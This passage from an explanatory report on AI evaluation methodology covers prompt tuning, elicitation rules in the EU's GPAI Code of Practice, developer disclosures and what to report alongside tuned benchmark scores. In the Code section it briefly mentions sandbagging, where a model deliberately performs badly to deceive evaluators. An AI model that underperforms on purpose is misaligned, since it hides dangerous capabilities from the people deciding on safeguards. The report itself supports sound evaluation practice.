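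These searches may have had little chance of finding the change that helped most on HELM, which was asking for written reasoning. Many starting prompts allowed only a bare answer, and the optimiser had to preserve the output format, so it probably couldn't add that request. It also ran for only three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini writing its own prompts. The study is reasonable evidence that tuning can't be assumed to help, but weak evidence that better prompts would not help this model.

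A good compromise for comparing what models know is to use the same prompt for all of them, with room for reasoning, and to accept any clear answer when scoring. In Aali and colleagues' experiments, a shared prompt of this kind produced nearly all the gain and used no labelled examples, so it couldn't have given the models the answers. Tuning the prompt for each model makes more sense when choosing a model for a particular product.

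### What safety evaluators have to do

Safety evaluations often test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer may release a model without necessary safeguards if the evaluation misses this ability, or add unneeded ones if the evaluation overstates it. Missing the ability is usually the worse error, so official guidance concentrates on preventing that.

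The main official text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and its chairs expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers (chairs' statement in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Signing is voluntary, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

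Developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and reduce the risk that a model deceives evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). These methods can include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computing time per question. Evaluators must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the tools that its expected users will have.

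The Code's definition of elicitation includes enhancing a model's capabilities as well as drawing out those it already has, in order to measure what someone could likely attain with the model. A prompt that supplies a missing method may therefore be a legitimate part of the test. If a criminal could write the same prompt, the danger is real whether the method came from the weights or the prompt. But if the prompt contains answers taken from the test, or expert knowledge that no likely attacker has, the score overstates the danger.

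The Code doesn't specifically require a control against this error, such as trying the same prompt on a model known to lack the ability. The closest requirement is that evaluations have "internal validity", meaning that flaws in the method don't undermine the results. Developers may show this by, for example, keeping test data out of training, checking statistical significance, controlling for confounding factors, or repeating the evaluation with prompts of different strength, but they don't have to do all of these. On resources, the Code calls for enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score, but makes no similar request about errors that might raise one.

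Overstating a model's ability can make a safety decision less cautious. Under the Code, a new model can count as "similarly safe" to an older reference model if it scores no higher on suitable benchmarks and meets other conditions about its risks and design. It is then exempt from independent outside evaluation. If evaluators tuned the prompts more thoroughly for the reference model, its inflated scores could hide that the new model is more capable.

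METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sets out a safety framework based partly on the Code. The framework keeps the Code's standards of validity and its requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating models. It also adds safety margins to allow for abilities that the tests may have missed. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for shared elicitation practices and published a checklist to help establish them.

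Developers report less detail than these rules would suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their elicitation methods. It lists methods for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but marks the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as "Not Mentioned".

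For its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic reported improving prompts by studying cases where the model failed. This is prompt optimisation by hand, so it carries the same risk of fitting the prompt to the test questions unless the final score comes from new questions. OpenAI reported using prompting and extra training where relevant, without specifying which evaluations used which method. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering in its weapons and cybersecurity tests. The Institute compared only methods for bringing out more ability, none of which checks whether the elicitation itself supplied the answer.

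Developers also gave models several attempts at a task. In some of its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. This is reasonable when the model has to break into a test computer and find a hidden code, because it can't guess the code and a real attacker could also keep trying. Counting any correct attempt as a success would be misleading for a multiple-choice test, because random guessing among four options gets at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time.

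Safety rankings also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt, though apparently less than some other rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by how often they gave harmful responses, using 12 different judge prompts. The average τ between the rankings was 0.89. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places, but some in the middle did. The judge prompts were all applied to the same responses, so the study doesn't show how the rankings would change if the requests to the models were worded differently.

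### What to report with a score

A tuned score is much easier to interpret if the report explains how the developers or researchers obtained it, but reports often omit this. *POSIX* (2024) noted that the documents announcing the most widely used models often didn't analyse how sensitive the models were to prompts. Mitra and Mahmud warn that published results from different tuning studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies differ in their data, starting prompts and feedback.

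Four items matter most. The examples in the table come from studies that did disclose them.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tuning data | Aali and colleagues used 35 training and 35 validation examples for MMLU-Pro, and 6,725 and 100 for GSM8K |
| Number of prompts tried | MIPROv2 ran 13 trials per search in the same study |
| Budget for each model | Sadjoli and colleagues allowed TextGrad 24 rewriting steps per model and dataset, with GPT-4o giving the feedback |
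| Plain and tuned scores | Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 64.8% with HELM's prompt, 69.4% with reasoning and 69.8% with MIPROv2 |

Every labelled example that influenced the prompt should count as tuning data, even if it only helped someone choose between two finished versions. A report should also say whether any of those examples reappear in the test. Mitra and Mahmud mention a published system whose developers used errors on held-out questions to guide a round of revisions.

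The number of prompts should include those from failed searches and manual edits, because they can also raise the best score by luck. The budget should be the same for every model in a comparison, or the report should explain why it differs. Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good prompts, as Model C's result showed, so repeated searches are worth reporting too.

The plain and tuned scores should be measured with the same questions, scoring rule and limit on answer length. Reporting the score after each change to the prompt also helps. If Aali and colleagues had published only Claude's 64.8% and 69.8%, readers might have credited MIPROv2 with the whole five-point gain. The score in between shows that 4.6 of those points came without any tuning.
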